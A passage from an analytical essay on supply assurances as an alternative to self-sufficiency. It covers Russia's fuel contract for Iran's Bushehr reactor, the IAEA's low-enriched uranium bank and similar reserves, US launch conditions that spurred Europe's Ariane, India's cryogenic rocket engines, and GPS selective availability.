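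Neither Iran nor Russia has much reason to hurry the return of spent fuel. Iran would be paying to give up material it may later find valuable, and Russia would be receiving radioactive waste. The return clause mainly benefits countries that fear an Iranian bomb, and they are not parties to the contract. Sokolski's proposal that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay for the shipments would at least put the cost on a country that wants them to happen.

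Inspectors have reported no diversion of Bushehr's fuel. In June 2026 the IAEA said it had been unable to carry out its duties at any declared Iranian site except Bushehr (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). Even there, inspectors had been absent for nine months. The IAEA (2025) recorded two inspections on 27 and 28 August 2025, Sokolski wrote in April 2026 that inspectors had not been back, and they returned on 1 June. A fully equipped state would need only one to three months to turn spent fuel into weapon parts. The agency's cameras at Bushehr store their pictures until an inspector collects them, and Iran has refused a system that would transmit them every few minutes.

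Sokolski also alleges that Iran used the Bushehr project as cover to buy equipment and technology for its secret weapons work. The United States had warned of this before the reactor was finished. Returning every fuel assembly would not have prevented such purchases.

### Why Iran went on enriching

Iran had said as early as 2005 that it would carry on developing its own fuel cycle, and it did so despite the Russian fuel contract. Supporters of the deal had hoped that guaranteed fuel would make an Iranian enrichment plant pointless. President George W. Bush made that argument when the first fuel arrived in 2007, and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, still describes the contract as "removing any justification for enrichment locally".

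Iran answers that a contract to fuel one reactor does not assure fuel for a whole programme. The 2005 contract covered ten years, and a reactor can run for forty or more. Russia has also begun a second unit at Bushehr and is due to build a third, although the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the second was only 17 per cent complete in early 2025. That September the two countries agreed on four more reactors at Sirik, on the Strait of Hormuz. If Russia fuelled them all, a quarrel with Moscow could put the fuel supply for every reactor at risk. Iran had already waited for Russian fuel in 2007, and it never received any from Eurodif.

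It is reasonable to worry about depending on a single supplier, but Iran's enrichment programme has done little to reduce that dependence. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 6 tonnes of uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 per cent. Bushehr's core holds 72 tons of fuel, so after two decades of effort Iran had about a twelfth of one load. It had also enriched other uranium to 60 per cent, which no power reactor needs. Iran's government would have made different choices if its main concern had been fuelling Bushehr.

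Bushehr is not a fair test of whether leasing can discourage enrichment, because Iran had decided on centrifuges ten years before Russia took on the reactor. Writing for Bellona on the day of the signing, Digges (2005) called the return clause "somewhat academic" given Iran's plans to mine uranium and make its own fuel. A fair test would need a country that had not yet decided whether to enrich.

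### Bushehr in two wars

No strikes were recorded on or near the station during the June 2025 war. Vladimir Putin reportedly dealt directly with Israel's leaders to protect the more than 200 Russian specialists there.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 came much closer to the reactor. On 17 March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres away, the IAEA confirmed (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). In early April Iran reported that a fragment had killed a guard (UN Geneva, *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack*, 2026). Two days later the IAEA said satellite images showed an impact 75 metres from the site's perimeter but no damage to the plant (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran reported another attack on the site on 27 April.

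Rosatom stopped building the new units and sent most of its people home. The number of Russians at the site fell from 639 on 3 March to about 320 by the end of the month. In April Rosatom planned to leave no more than 50 volunteers, mainly to look after the construction equipment and the workers' camp, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). Likhachev later told the Russian broadcaster Vesti that 20 had stayed through the worst days. The reactor was still running in late March, and Iran had no plans to shut it down. With so few Russians left, Iranian operators must have been doing most of the work, so they have learned to run the station even though they cannot make its fuel.

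Rosatom's staff returned in the autumn, and 80 of them were working on the new units in late September, when the operating reactor was about to shut for planned maintenance (Rossiyskaya Gazeta). By 13 November Rosatom had 180 people at the site and intended to raise that to 300, RIA Novosti reported. The working reactor was still using Russian uranium. This is better evidence of Rosatom's commitment than of whether fuel can be delivered during fighting, because a reactor of this type runs for a year or more between refuellings and can outlast a short interruption in supply.

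The war also showed an advantage of supplied fuel that its advocates had not stressed. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat. Yet inspectors had been at Bushehr in September. Vesti reported that, according to an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, those visits took place under both the contract with Russia and Iran's safeguards obligations. Bushehr is also the site where Iran has least to hide, so the contract may not fully explain the visits. But the contract gave Iran a practical reason to admit inspectors when it was refusing them elsewhere.

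### What limits wider use

Leasing requires a country willing to keep other countries' spent fuel, and very few are. Britain and France have reprocessed foreign fuel but send the waste back to the customer, as Bellona explains. In the United States, the idea of storing India's spent fuel there was unpopular. Russia offered to keep the waste as well, so its terms were unusually attractive and its customers had no obvious alternative.

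Changing the supplier of fresh fuel is also hard, because fuel assemblies have to fit the reactor. Reactors of Bushehr's Russian design use hexagonal assemblies, while most Western reactors use square ones. Rosatom's *Iran Buys New Fuel* describes how Iran needed a contract addendum just to switch to a newer Russian assembly that holds more uranium and leaves less waste. The American company Westinghouse has learned to make fuel for Ukraine's Russian-built reactors, but that took years of testing, and US sanctions rule out a similar sale to Iran. If Russia stopped deliveries, Iran would need both enriched uranium and a manufacturer able to make assemblies that fit.

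## The IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel

A country that buys reactor fuel abroad has few sellers to choose from, because China, France, Russia, the United States and the European company Urenco do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply and cannot find another. The agency owns this stock, which it calls the LEU Bank. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors approved the plan in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019. Supporters hoped this fallback would give governments less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

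### Donors, sellers and quantities

The first money came from NTI, a private group, which offered $50 million in September 2006 with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer required the IAEA to approve a reserve and its member states to add $100 million in cash or uranium. According to Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, NTI left the location and the rules of access to the agency. NTI set a two-year deadline, which it extended three times.

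The United States gave $49.5 million to the reserve, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan also contributed, and it rents the storage building to the IAEA for one euro a year. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the donors pledged about $150 million to cover the uranium and the running costs until 2036.

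Governments that export uranium often keep a right to approve any later transfer of it. If the bank's uranium had carried this condition, a country that had quarrelled with its supplier might have needed that supplier's consent to use the reserve. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, describes how some exporting states wanted to keep these rights, while the agency's staff insisted on uranium that the IAEA could pass on under its own rules. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders in October 2019. That December, Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom delivered another 28, filled with Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched.

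The 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contain about 61 tonnes of uranium, since the compound is about 68 per cent uranium by weight. The IAEA equates this with one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three reloads of about 20 tonnes each. As uranium dioxide, the form used in fuel rods, it would weigh about 69 tonnes, close to the 72 tons of fuel in Bushehr's core. The bank could keep one large reactor running for about three years, or three reactors for one year. That is far too little to supply a country with many reactors, and Rauf puts the world market at more than 380 reloads a year.

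A single 20-tonne reload, enriched to just under 5 per cent, contains about 1,000 kg of uranium-235, or 13 times the IAEA's 75 kg threshold for potential bomb material. Only a buyer with an enrichment plant could enrich it further for a bomb, but the bank's rules do not exclude such buyers.

### From a request to a loaded reactor

To draw on the reserve, a government has to show that exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant. According to the IAEA, it must also be unable to buy uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. The reserve is not meant for a buyer that has failed to pay or whose supplier stopped because of a breach of non-proliferation commitments. It can be hard to tell which of these reasons is behind an interruption, as it was when Russia held back Bushehr's first fuel in 2007.

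The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA must have concluded, in its latest annual safeguards report, that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue that concerns the country.

The director general decides whether a request passes these tests and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote on individual requests at Angarsk either, because some of its members might be the governments that had cut off the requesting country's supply, according to Anton Khlopkov's chapter on the Russian reserve in Yudin's volume. Relying on an existing safeguards report also makes it harder to invent an accusation during an unrelated quarrel. Hostile governments could still try to block a country by getting the Board to open a safeguards issue about it.

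Next, the buyer signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The buyer is therefore assured of a quantity but not a price, and whatever stopped its deliveries might also have raised uranium prices for everyone.

Under the agreement, the buyer may use the uranium only as fuel for the power plant that lost its supply. It needs the IAEA's permission to enrich the uranium further, re-export it or reprocess the spent fuel. The restrictions also cover any plutonium the reactor makes from the uranium. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's export controls. They are still promises that a buyer with its own centrifuges could break, although inspectors would be watching the material.

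The buyer takes ownership of the uranium at the Ulba plant and becomes liable for accidents from then on. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the cylinders would leave by train, probably through Russia to St Petersburg. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, has agreed to let the IAEA's uranium through without interference, and the agency also has a transit agreement with China. Orano's shipment took more than four weeks to travel in the other direction.

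Before a reactor can use the hexafluoride from Kazakhstan, a factory has to convert it to uranium dioxide, press it into pellets and seal the pellets in assemblies that fit the reactor. The news agency Trend pointed out after the 2010 vote that few countries could make fuel rods, and buyers had no guarantee that any of them would agree to do so. This is a serious gap for a country with Russian-designed reactors, because it would need a new manufacturer as well as new uranium if Russia cut it off.

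### Angarsk, Britain and the United States

Three other arrangements offer similar insurance. They differ mainly in who has the power to refuse.

| Assurance | What it offers | Who can refuse | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | 90 tonnes of hexafluoride in Kazakhstan | IAEA director general | The country fails the supply or safeguards tests |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes of hexafluoride in Russia | IAEA director general | Much the same tests |
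| British guarantee | A promise not to interrupt an existing contract | The supplier's government | Its international obligations or published export rules, or a lapse in the buyer's safeguards record |
| US reserve | A stock held by the US Department of Energy | The US government | US export law and policy |

Russia's reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, came into operation first. The agreement with the IAEA took effect in January 2011, and Russia pays for the storage and inspections. Rosatom's head described the reserve's 120 tonnes as two loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but they amount to about one and a third loads by the measure the IAEA uses for its own bank.

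Formally, the agreement gives Russia no discretion. When the director general notifies it of a request, Russia must deliver the uranium to St Petersburg and arrange the export licences in time. But the uranium belongs to Russia and stays on Russian soil until then. If the two sides disagree, the agreement provides only for consultations, and either side can end it on a year's notice. A country that fears Russia in particular would therefore be unwise to count on the reserve.

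Ukraine had a stronger claim than most countries because in 2010 it took a 10 per cent stake in the international enrichment centre that stores the reserve. The stake entitled it to 60,000 SWU of enrichment a year, less than half of what one 1,000-megawatt reactor needs, and Ukraine had 15 reactors. In 2022 Russia, which hosts the centre, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Under the British guarantee, which involves no stock of uranium, a supplier government promises not to obstruct an enrichment contract that a buyer has already signed, and the IAEA confirms that the buyer meets the safeguards conditions. The model agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), lasts for up to three years at a time. It allows the supplier government to revoke the export licence where its international obligations or its "published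 export licensing standards" require this. Those standards include domestic legislation and are not limited to the ones in force at signing, so a new law like the US Act of 1978 could end supply without breaking the agreement.

The model is much better drafted than the 1963 Tarapur agreement in one respect. The buyer's promises about military use, reprocessing and inspection continue after the agreement expires, which would prevent a later dispute over who controls the spent fuel. The supplier can also demand its uranium back if the buyer breaks those promises, or if the supplier has revoked the licence under a new law of its own. The second condition makes the guarantee still less attractive to a nervous buyer.

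The US government alone decides who can draw on the American reserve. The U.S. Department of Energy (2011) announced it as a backup for American buyers and for foreign buyers supplied through US persons. The department's non-proliferation office evaluates requests (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023). Nuclear exports also need a US licence, and the fuel for Tarapur was held up at the licensing stage. The reserve can therefore protect a buyer if another supplier fails, but it offers little protection if the United States itself withholds fuel.

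### The dispute over Article IV

Some early proposals for a fuel bank would have required countries to give up enrichment in return for access. Many developing countries saw this as an attack on the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey, 2010) quotes a 2009 statement in which the treaty's non-aligned members rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". Some non-supplier states also suspected that the suppliers wanted to form a cartel and corner the market.

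The Board usually decides by consensus, but it approved the Angarsk reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8. According to a diplomat cited in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against it. A year later the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

The country-by-country record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight opponents had switched to voting in favour. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer on the Board, and Pakistan was absent. India, which had abstained in 2009, voted yes and explained that it wanted to take part as a supplier. It could not have been a customer, because it has never placed all its nuclear plants under inspection.

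To win the vote, supporters had dropped any link between the bank and renouncing a national fuel cycle. The founding document says that receiving uranium "shall not require giving up the right" to develop one. This answers the legal objection well, but the political suspicion was harder to answer because it was largely correct. Harvey, who is sympathetic to the reserves, concedes that their promoters wanted fewer national enrichment plants and hoped to lure developing countries away from building them. A US official told Horner that non-proliferation was Washington's main aim, while other governments simply wanted an insurance policy.

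Corey Hinderstein of NTI explained why supporters worried about enrichment even in trustworthy countries. A government may build a plant for innocent reasons and a later government may misuse it, and each new owner is another possible source of leaks and exports. This is a reasonable argument for wanting fewer plants, but it gives a country no reason to forgo its own. Once supporters dropped the condition that countries renounce enrichment, they could offer only reassurance about fuel supply, which sways only governments that are worried about it.

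It was unclear how many governments were worried about their fuel supply. The Board noted in its 2009 resolution that "the good operation of the market already provides assurances of supply". Harvey thought that few states, or even none, might join the Russian reserve if most judged the market good enough. In a joint statement four days before the 2009 vote, Russia and the United States had described such reserves as safety nets for countries that wanted more assurance than the market gave.

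Iran had complained for years about unreliable supply, but it was ineligible for the fuel bank because of its safeguards violations. Its envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the bank "a new problem", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fox News. Its foreign minister said that Iran would agree to a bank if it had a branch in Iran, the Iran Times reported.

### Why has nobody used it?

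The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the Ulba plant as saying that nobody had requested the uranium since the bank became fully operational in December 2019. No request has become public since that article. The stock appears to be in good order. An IAEA team reviewed its safety and security in September 2025 and was pleased with how the bank was working, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

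The IAEA designed the reserve for rare use, and it can succeed without ever supplying fuel. Deposit insurance can similarly prevent a bank run without paying out any money, because savers who know their money is safe leave it in the bank. A government that knows it could replace a lost fuel delivery may decide not to build an enrichment plant, and the only visible result would be the absence of that plant.

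The other reading is that the bank insures against a risk that was not driving countries' decisions about enrichment, and I think the evidence favours it. Rauf counted 30 countries with nuclear power in 2015 and listed where enrichment was under way, which comes to 13 countries if Urenco's three home countries are counted separately. The other 17 were running reactors without an enrichment plant, four years before the bank held any uranium. They had apparently concluded that the market was reliable enough, or that a plant would cost too much.

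The eligibility rules narrow the bank's influence further. The bank supplies only countries that accept full inspection. India lost its American fuel because it refused that condition, and Iran was in dispute with the Board over safeguards when Russia delayed Bushehr's first fuel. Neither could have drawn on such a reserve, though both had more reason than most to fear a cut-off. The bank is for a country with a clean record that has lost every supplier for unrelated political reasons, which must be rare in a market with several sellers.

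A reserve reduces what a country would lose if its fuel supply were cut off, so it changes a decision to build an enrichment plant only in borderline cases where supply is the main worry. Three reloads may make that difference for a few small nuclear programmes, and at $150 million over about 20 years the reserve does not have to influence many of them to be worth its cost. But no government appears to have given up enrichment because of it.

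### The Emirates' renunciation

The United Arab Emirates is the nearest thing to a test. In an April 2008 policy paper, its government said it would develop nuclear power without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel at home. It banned both in its 2009 nuclear law, and its cooperation agreement with the United States that year made the promise binding.

The promise came more than two years before the Board approved the IAEA's bank and eleven years before the uranium arrived, so the bank itself cannot have been the reason. The prospect of one might have helped. The Emirates had pledged its $10 million by March 2009 and co-sponsored the resolution that created the bank, so it presumably saw some value in a reserve.

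The United Arab Emirates, though, protected its fuel supply mainly through ordinary commercial contracts. In 2012 its nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion over 15 years with six suppliers of uranium and of conversion and enrichment services. The country now has four reactors of about 1,400 megawatts each. If fuel needs rise in proportion to output, refuelling all four once would take about 114 tonnes of uranium, nearly twice what the bank contains.

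Renouncing enrichment also made it much easier for the Emirates to obtain American cooperation, which it needed because the South Korean reactors it chose contain American technology. No fuel reserve could have provided that cooperation. The Emirates had no enrichment plant to close and little prospect of running one economically for four reactors.

Even so, the United Arab Emirates' commitment not to enrich uranium is conditional. Under the 2009 agreement, it can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another country in the Middle East more favourable terms. An American deal that allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich could therefore reopen the question of enrichment in the Emirates, even if its fuel had always arrived on time.

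## Satellites, launches and navigation: services in place of designs

The Emirates can burn the fuel they have already bought even if deliveries stop. A country that pays for a satellite launch, or steers its ships by another country's navigation signal, has no such stock if the supplier stops. The United States has offered such services since the 1960s, first to its allies and later to everyone. Europe, India and China used them and still built their own rockets or navigation systems.

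### A shared network and its launcher

Eleven countries founded Intelsat in August 1964 to own and run a single world network of communications satellites. A satellite 36,000 km above the equator orbits once a day, so it stays over the same point and can relay calls and television across an ocean. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, opened a commercial service in the summer of 1965, and its third generation of satellites made the service worldwide in 1969, according to the European Space Agency. Membership later passed 100 countries, according to a history booklet from COMSAT, the private company that represented the United States.

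Members of Intelsat, which some proposals for sharing AI now take as a model, paid and voted in proportion to the traffic they expected to send. Comsat, the American member, started with a 61 per cent share, against 30 per cent for all the European countries, and also managed the network. By 1971 the United States supplied 52 per cent of the capital, and Intelsat spent 92 per cent of its money there. Grosselin argues that American satellite policy in these years put ties with other countries, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit, though the contracts suggest that the profit was also substantial. Still, any member with a ground station could use the satellites, whereas Iran never received enriched uranium from its share of Eurodif.

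US officials worried that some Intelsat members would launch a rival network. Bundy (1965) told government departments in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* that President Johnson had approved a policy on help for foreign communications satellites. The policy ruled out assistance that would significantly encourage such systems, and required written assurances that recipients of any other help would follow Intelsat's rules.

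Two years later Rostow (1967), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, circulated a milder version. It opened with a commitment to international cooperation in space but kept the main restriction. The United States could refuse any technology critical to building a communications satellite system if the recipient would use it in a way that undermined the single global network. Critical technology included complete satellites and rockets, their engineering drawings, the methods for making them, and launches. Ground stations and ordinary scientific publications stayed unrestricted. Officials did not have to accept a buyer's stated purpose, and the same limits applied to experimental and operational satellites.

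A foreign government could therefore easily buy the equipment for using American satellites, but not the means of replacing them. Launches mattered most, because only the United States and the Soviet Union could put a satellite of this kind into orbit. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memorandum from President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, observed that no country could set up a regional system without a launch, and that "this is the one area where the United States can protect its commitments". The office did not want to promise a launch even to Canada, which was planning a purely domestic satellite. If Canada got a launch outside Intelsat, France would ask for the same and, if refused, would say that the North Americans had rigged the rules for themselves.

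### The conditions on Symphonie

France had in mind Symphonie, a satellite it was building with West Germany. The two governments had merged their separate projects in June 1967. The CIA intelligence memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) lists their motives as a stronger aerospace industry, more of Intelsat's contracts, and more influence over how the world's satellite network would develop. By the end of 1970 the project's cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973. The partners had also failed to buy several important subsystems from American manufacturers. The CIA had little doubt that they could develop these themselves, but doing so would cause more delay.

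The Symphonie satellites were to fly on Europa II, a rocket that a group of European countries was developing. In 1968 Symphonie's directors also asked the American space agency, NASA, for launches. NASA replied that October that it would launch the satellites for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. The head of the French space agency at first thought this was a good answer. A French foreign ministry official also approved, but regretted that the American definition of an experiment seemed to exclude regular government traffic. Symphonie's directors came to read the reply as a refusal to launch any European satellite meant for daily use.

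American suspicion had some basis. According to the CIA, a French official indicated in early 1968 that Symphonie would go into operational use after testing. Later that year, the same official said France had dropped the idea but might build an operational system afterwards.

By 1971, the wider question of whether Europe could count on American rockets at all had become part of a negotiation in which NASA wanted European countries to help develop the Space Shuttle. Rogers reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that if the Europeans gave up their own launcher to join, they would insist on an assurance that the United States would launch their regional communications satellites. It was difficult to give this assurance without harming Intelsat, whose new charter allowed regional systems if they did no significant economic harm to the global one.

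The assurance became weaker as the negotiators tried to write it down. In October 1970 the State Department offered to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to vote against a satellite to block it. Intelsat then had 77 members, so blocking a satellite would take 52 votes, and the support of 26 governments would be enough to prevent that. In February 1971 the department explained that it required two-thirds in favour, which meant Europe would need the support of 52 governments instead of 26.

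The United States offered better terms that September, in a letter reproduced in NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971). It would launch any satellite that Intelsat recommended. It also expected to launch any satellite it had supported there, even if Intelsat voted against it. It would decide on the rest case by case. Europeans would pay the same price and wait no longer than comparable American customers, and could buy a rocket to launch from their own soil. The United States would probably support the one European system it had examined.

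Under the letter, launches still required approval from either Intelsat or Washington. At a White House meeting that August, two officials had called the formula a "blatant U.S. veto" and proposed selling Europe rockets for any peaceful purpose. The State Department's negotiator replied that Comsat and an influential senator would not accept that. In June 1972 the same negotiator told the Europeans that the United States would not support a satellite that covered North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. The general policy President Nixon published in October again tied launches to international agreements.

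Europa II failed on its first flight in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. Symphonie's directors briefly considered a Soviet rocket, then went back to NASA. *Le programme Symphonie* (2014), a history of the project by the French space agency CNES, describes the offer that arrived on 29 June 1973. Article XVI of the offer required the French government to confirm that the satellite was experimental and to forgo certain uses, notably commercial ones. France found this unacceptable, while West Germany was ready to sign and renegotiate later. A year of talks moved the issue from the contract to an exchange of diplomatic notes, which *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, in the Treaties and Other International Acts Series, dates to 21 and 24 June 1974. France and West Germany confirmed the satellite's experimental status and promised to follow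 Intelsat's decisions if that status changed.

NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, but the United States had limited what they could be used for. France still ran what CNES calls "operational" experiments with telephone, radio and television links, and by 1984 users in 34 countries had taken part. However, France could not sell a service in competition with Intelsat, and without such sales nobody could have recovered the cost of the project.

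### Why Europe built Ariane

On 31 July 1973, a month after NASA's offer, ten European countries agreed to build the rocket that became Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's own account, gives the American condition on Symphonie as the impetus. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without conditions.

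The Rogers memorandum supports Lebeau on one point. European governments were willing to discuss giving up their launcher in return for a dependable promise, so a better promise might have kept them as customers. They had also put a rough price on independence in late 1971, when their joint space research organisation decided to prefer a European rocket as long as it cost no more than 125 per cent of the foreign alternative. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay whatever the European rocket cost, including its development.

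But Europe wanted a launcher before it had a grievance over Symphonie. France put a satellite into orbit with its own Diamant rocket in 1965, and the organisation that built Europa dates from 1964, a year before Johnson's policy. Venditti (2019) traces the search for technological independence that led to Ariane to the start of the 1960s. General de Gaulle objected on principle to American monopolies in space, nuclear weapons and finance.

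The American conditions affected all the European governments but persuaded few of them to back a European launcher. Britain thought it wasteful to duplicate American rockets, Italy wanted contracts for its industry, and West Germany lost enthusiasm when Europa II failed. Only France and Belgium supported a European launcher throughout. The July 1973 agreement was a trade in which West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the Shuttle, Britain got a maritime communications satellite, and France got Ariane and paid most of its cost. French engineers had made the agreement easier to reach by proposing a simple rocket based largely on technology they already had.

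The conditions on Symphonie probably mattered most within that bargain. France already wanted a launcher, but the conditions gave its supporters a current example to cite just when Europa's failure had made their case hardest to argue. Even with a firm American promise, France would still have wanted Ariane and looked for partners.

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, according to ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), less than six and a half years after the decision to build it and about fifteen years after Europe's first joint attempt at a launcher. European engineers learned how to prepare a payload by sending satellites up on American rockets, but they learned little about building the rocket. They learned more from the cooperation that accompanied the launches. In 1967 a European team visited NASA to discuss management and how to put a satellite into geostationary orbit, although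 NASA avoided commenting on their plans for more powerful upper stages. European firms learned to build satellites through Intelsat contracts. Foreign suppliers, mainly European, had no share in the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 per cent of the second, 6 per cent of the third and at least 28 per cent of the fourth.

Intelsat became one of Ariane's first customers. The official who proposed Arianespace, the company that sells the launches, recalls in Via Satellite that Intelsat's order made the plan more credible. By the 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market. The American conditions, which were meant to protect Intelsat from competition, had helped create a competitor to the American launch industry.

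### India's rocket engines

A satellite launcher can be turned into a missile, but American officials had not always seen European rockets as a threat. In 1966 NASA's administrator suggested encouraging France to develop upper stages that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, because the work would draw money and engineers away from its nuclear missiles, which used solid fuel. About 25 years later, the United States imposed sanctions to stop India from learning to build the same kind of engine.

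Cryogenic engines use propellants that have to be extremely cold. Hydrogen is liquid only below about −253 °C, and the pumps and seals must work at that temperature close to a very hot combustion chamber. But these engines produce more thrust from each kilogram of propellant, which India's space agency, ISRO, needed to lift heavy communications satellites towards geostationary orbit. In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for two engines and the technology to make more.

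The United States objected that the sale broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export rules that it and six allies adopted in 1987. In May 1992 it imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos, which barred both organisations from American government contracts and much trade with the United States for two years. India replied that the engine was useless for a missile, because liquid hydrogen boils away and a missile has to stand ready for long periods. This was a good answer about the engine, but the United States had better grounds for distrusting the programme as a whole, since the Agni missile that India first tested in 1989 used the solid-fuel first stage of an Indian satellite launcher.

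Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way in July 1993 and agreed to deliver finished engines, eventually seven, but not the technology. In September it signed agreements with the United States that let it sell commercial launches and be paid to take part in the space station. The United States thus compensated Russia for withholding the technology, while India, which lost it, had no part in the bargain.

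India's case shows unusually clearly what withholding a design can achieve, because Russia first agreed to sell it rocket engines with the design, and then agreed to sell only the engines. Russia delivered them, and they flew on six Indian rockets between 2001 and 2010, not all of which succeeded. ISRO had started its own engine project in 1994. Its first engine failed in flight in April 2010, and its second put a satellite of nearly two tonnes into orbit on 5 January 2014, twenty years after the project began.

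Not all of those twenty years can be blamed on the missing technology. Russian engineers would have needed time to teach ISRO's staff, and Indian industry would have needed time to set up production. If that had taken until 1999, the revision of the contract delayed India by about fifteen years. But the first Ariane flew with a hydrogen-burning stage less than seven years after the decision to build the rocket, and China flew such a stage in 1984. France had worked on hydrogen engines since the 1960s, so seven years understates the time Europe needed. The comparison still suggests that a country can develop such a stage alone in about ten years, and that some of India's delay came from its own budgets, test failures and priorities. The Russian engines also made the work less urgent, because India could fly them in the meantime.

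India may have learned the design from the sale anyway. Indian engineers had worked in Russia under the original contract, and they later handled the finished engines for years. The Indian engine has nearly the same thrust as the Russian one and the same *staged combustion* cycle, in which the gas that drives the pumps then burns in the main chamber. This is stronger evidence of conversion than exists for China's centrifuges, but it does not show whether the knowledge came from the drawings and training India received before July 1993 or from the engines it received afterwards.

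Learning from Russia may even have slowed India down. The staged combustion cycle it learned is efficient but hard to master, and ISRO chose a simpler cycle for its next, much larger cryogenic engine, which first flew in 2017. Without Russian help, a country might have started with the simpler cycle. Either way, the United States delayed an Indian cryogenic engine but did not prevent it, and the delay had little effect on India's missiles, which do not use liquid hydrogen.

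### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a different kind of service, because the United States broadcasts it to everyone and cannot tell who is listening. A receiver calculates its position from the time that signals from at least four satellites take to arrive. The American military built the system for its own use. After a Soviet fighter shot down an off-course South Korean airliner in September 1983, President Reagan promised civilians free use of it.

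The American military wanted to share navigation without giving an enemy the accuracy to aim weapons. It broadcast an encrypted signal for its own and allied forces alongside an open one, and from 1990 it deliberately made the open one less accurate by varying its timing, a method called *selective availability*. The signal travels at the speed of light, about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of a third of a millionth of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 100 metres. Military receivers had the keys to remove the error. The official standard for everyone else was a horizontal error of no more than 100 metres, 95 per cent of the time.

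President Clinton announced on 1 May 2000 that the degradation would end that night. Measurements at an American reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, show the difference:

| Open GPS signal | Radius containing 95 per cent of the measured positions |
|---|---|
| With selective availability | 45 metres |
| Without it | 6.3 metres |

By then the separation was already failing. Someone with a receiver at a precisely known location can measure the deliberate error and broadcast it, and nearby receivers can subtract it. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting the error that the US military was adding. During the Gulf War of 1991, the military had switched the degradation off because it was short of military receivers and its troops were using civilian ones.

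Clinton also said that the United States had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region when its security was at stake. This was a better form of control because regional denial affects no one until it is used, while selective availability had slightly inconvenienced every civilian user every day. For a foreign government, though, a known inaccuracy had given way to the risk of losing the signal when it was needed most. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the equipment for selective availability.

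### What happened at Kargil

India is supposed to have suffered such a cut-off in 1999. In the usual story, which The Times of India retold in 2014, the Indian army asked the United States for GPS data while trying to dislodge Pakistani troops from mountain positions near Kargil in Kashmir. The Americans refused, and India decided to build its own navigation system.

The story that the United States refused India's request for GPS does not fit how the system works, because any receiver could pick up the open signal without permission. The United States could have refused access to the encrypted signal, but it shared that only with allies and had never promised it to India. It could also have blocked the open signal over Kashmir, but accounts of the Indian air campaign describe MiG-21 pilots timing their bombing runs with handheld GPS receivers and stopwatches, which suggests it did not.

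Clinton's statement of May 2000 is the closest primary evidence that the United States denied India GPS during the Kargil war. It confirms that regional denial was possible within a year of the war, but not that anyone used it at Kargil. People who repeat the story rarely cite an American or Indian document from 1999 that records a request or a refusal. The United States may have refused an Indian request for the encrypted signal or other American data, but a general denial of GPS looks unlikely. It also fits poorly with India's work in the following decade with the American company Raytheon on a network that makes GPS accurate enough for landing aircraft.

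### Galileo, BeiDou and NavIC

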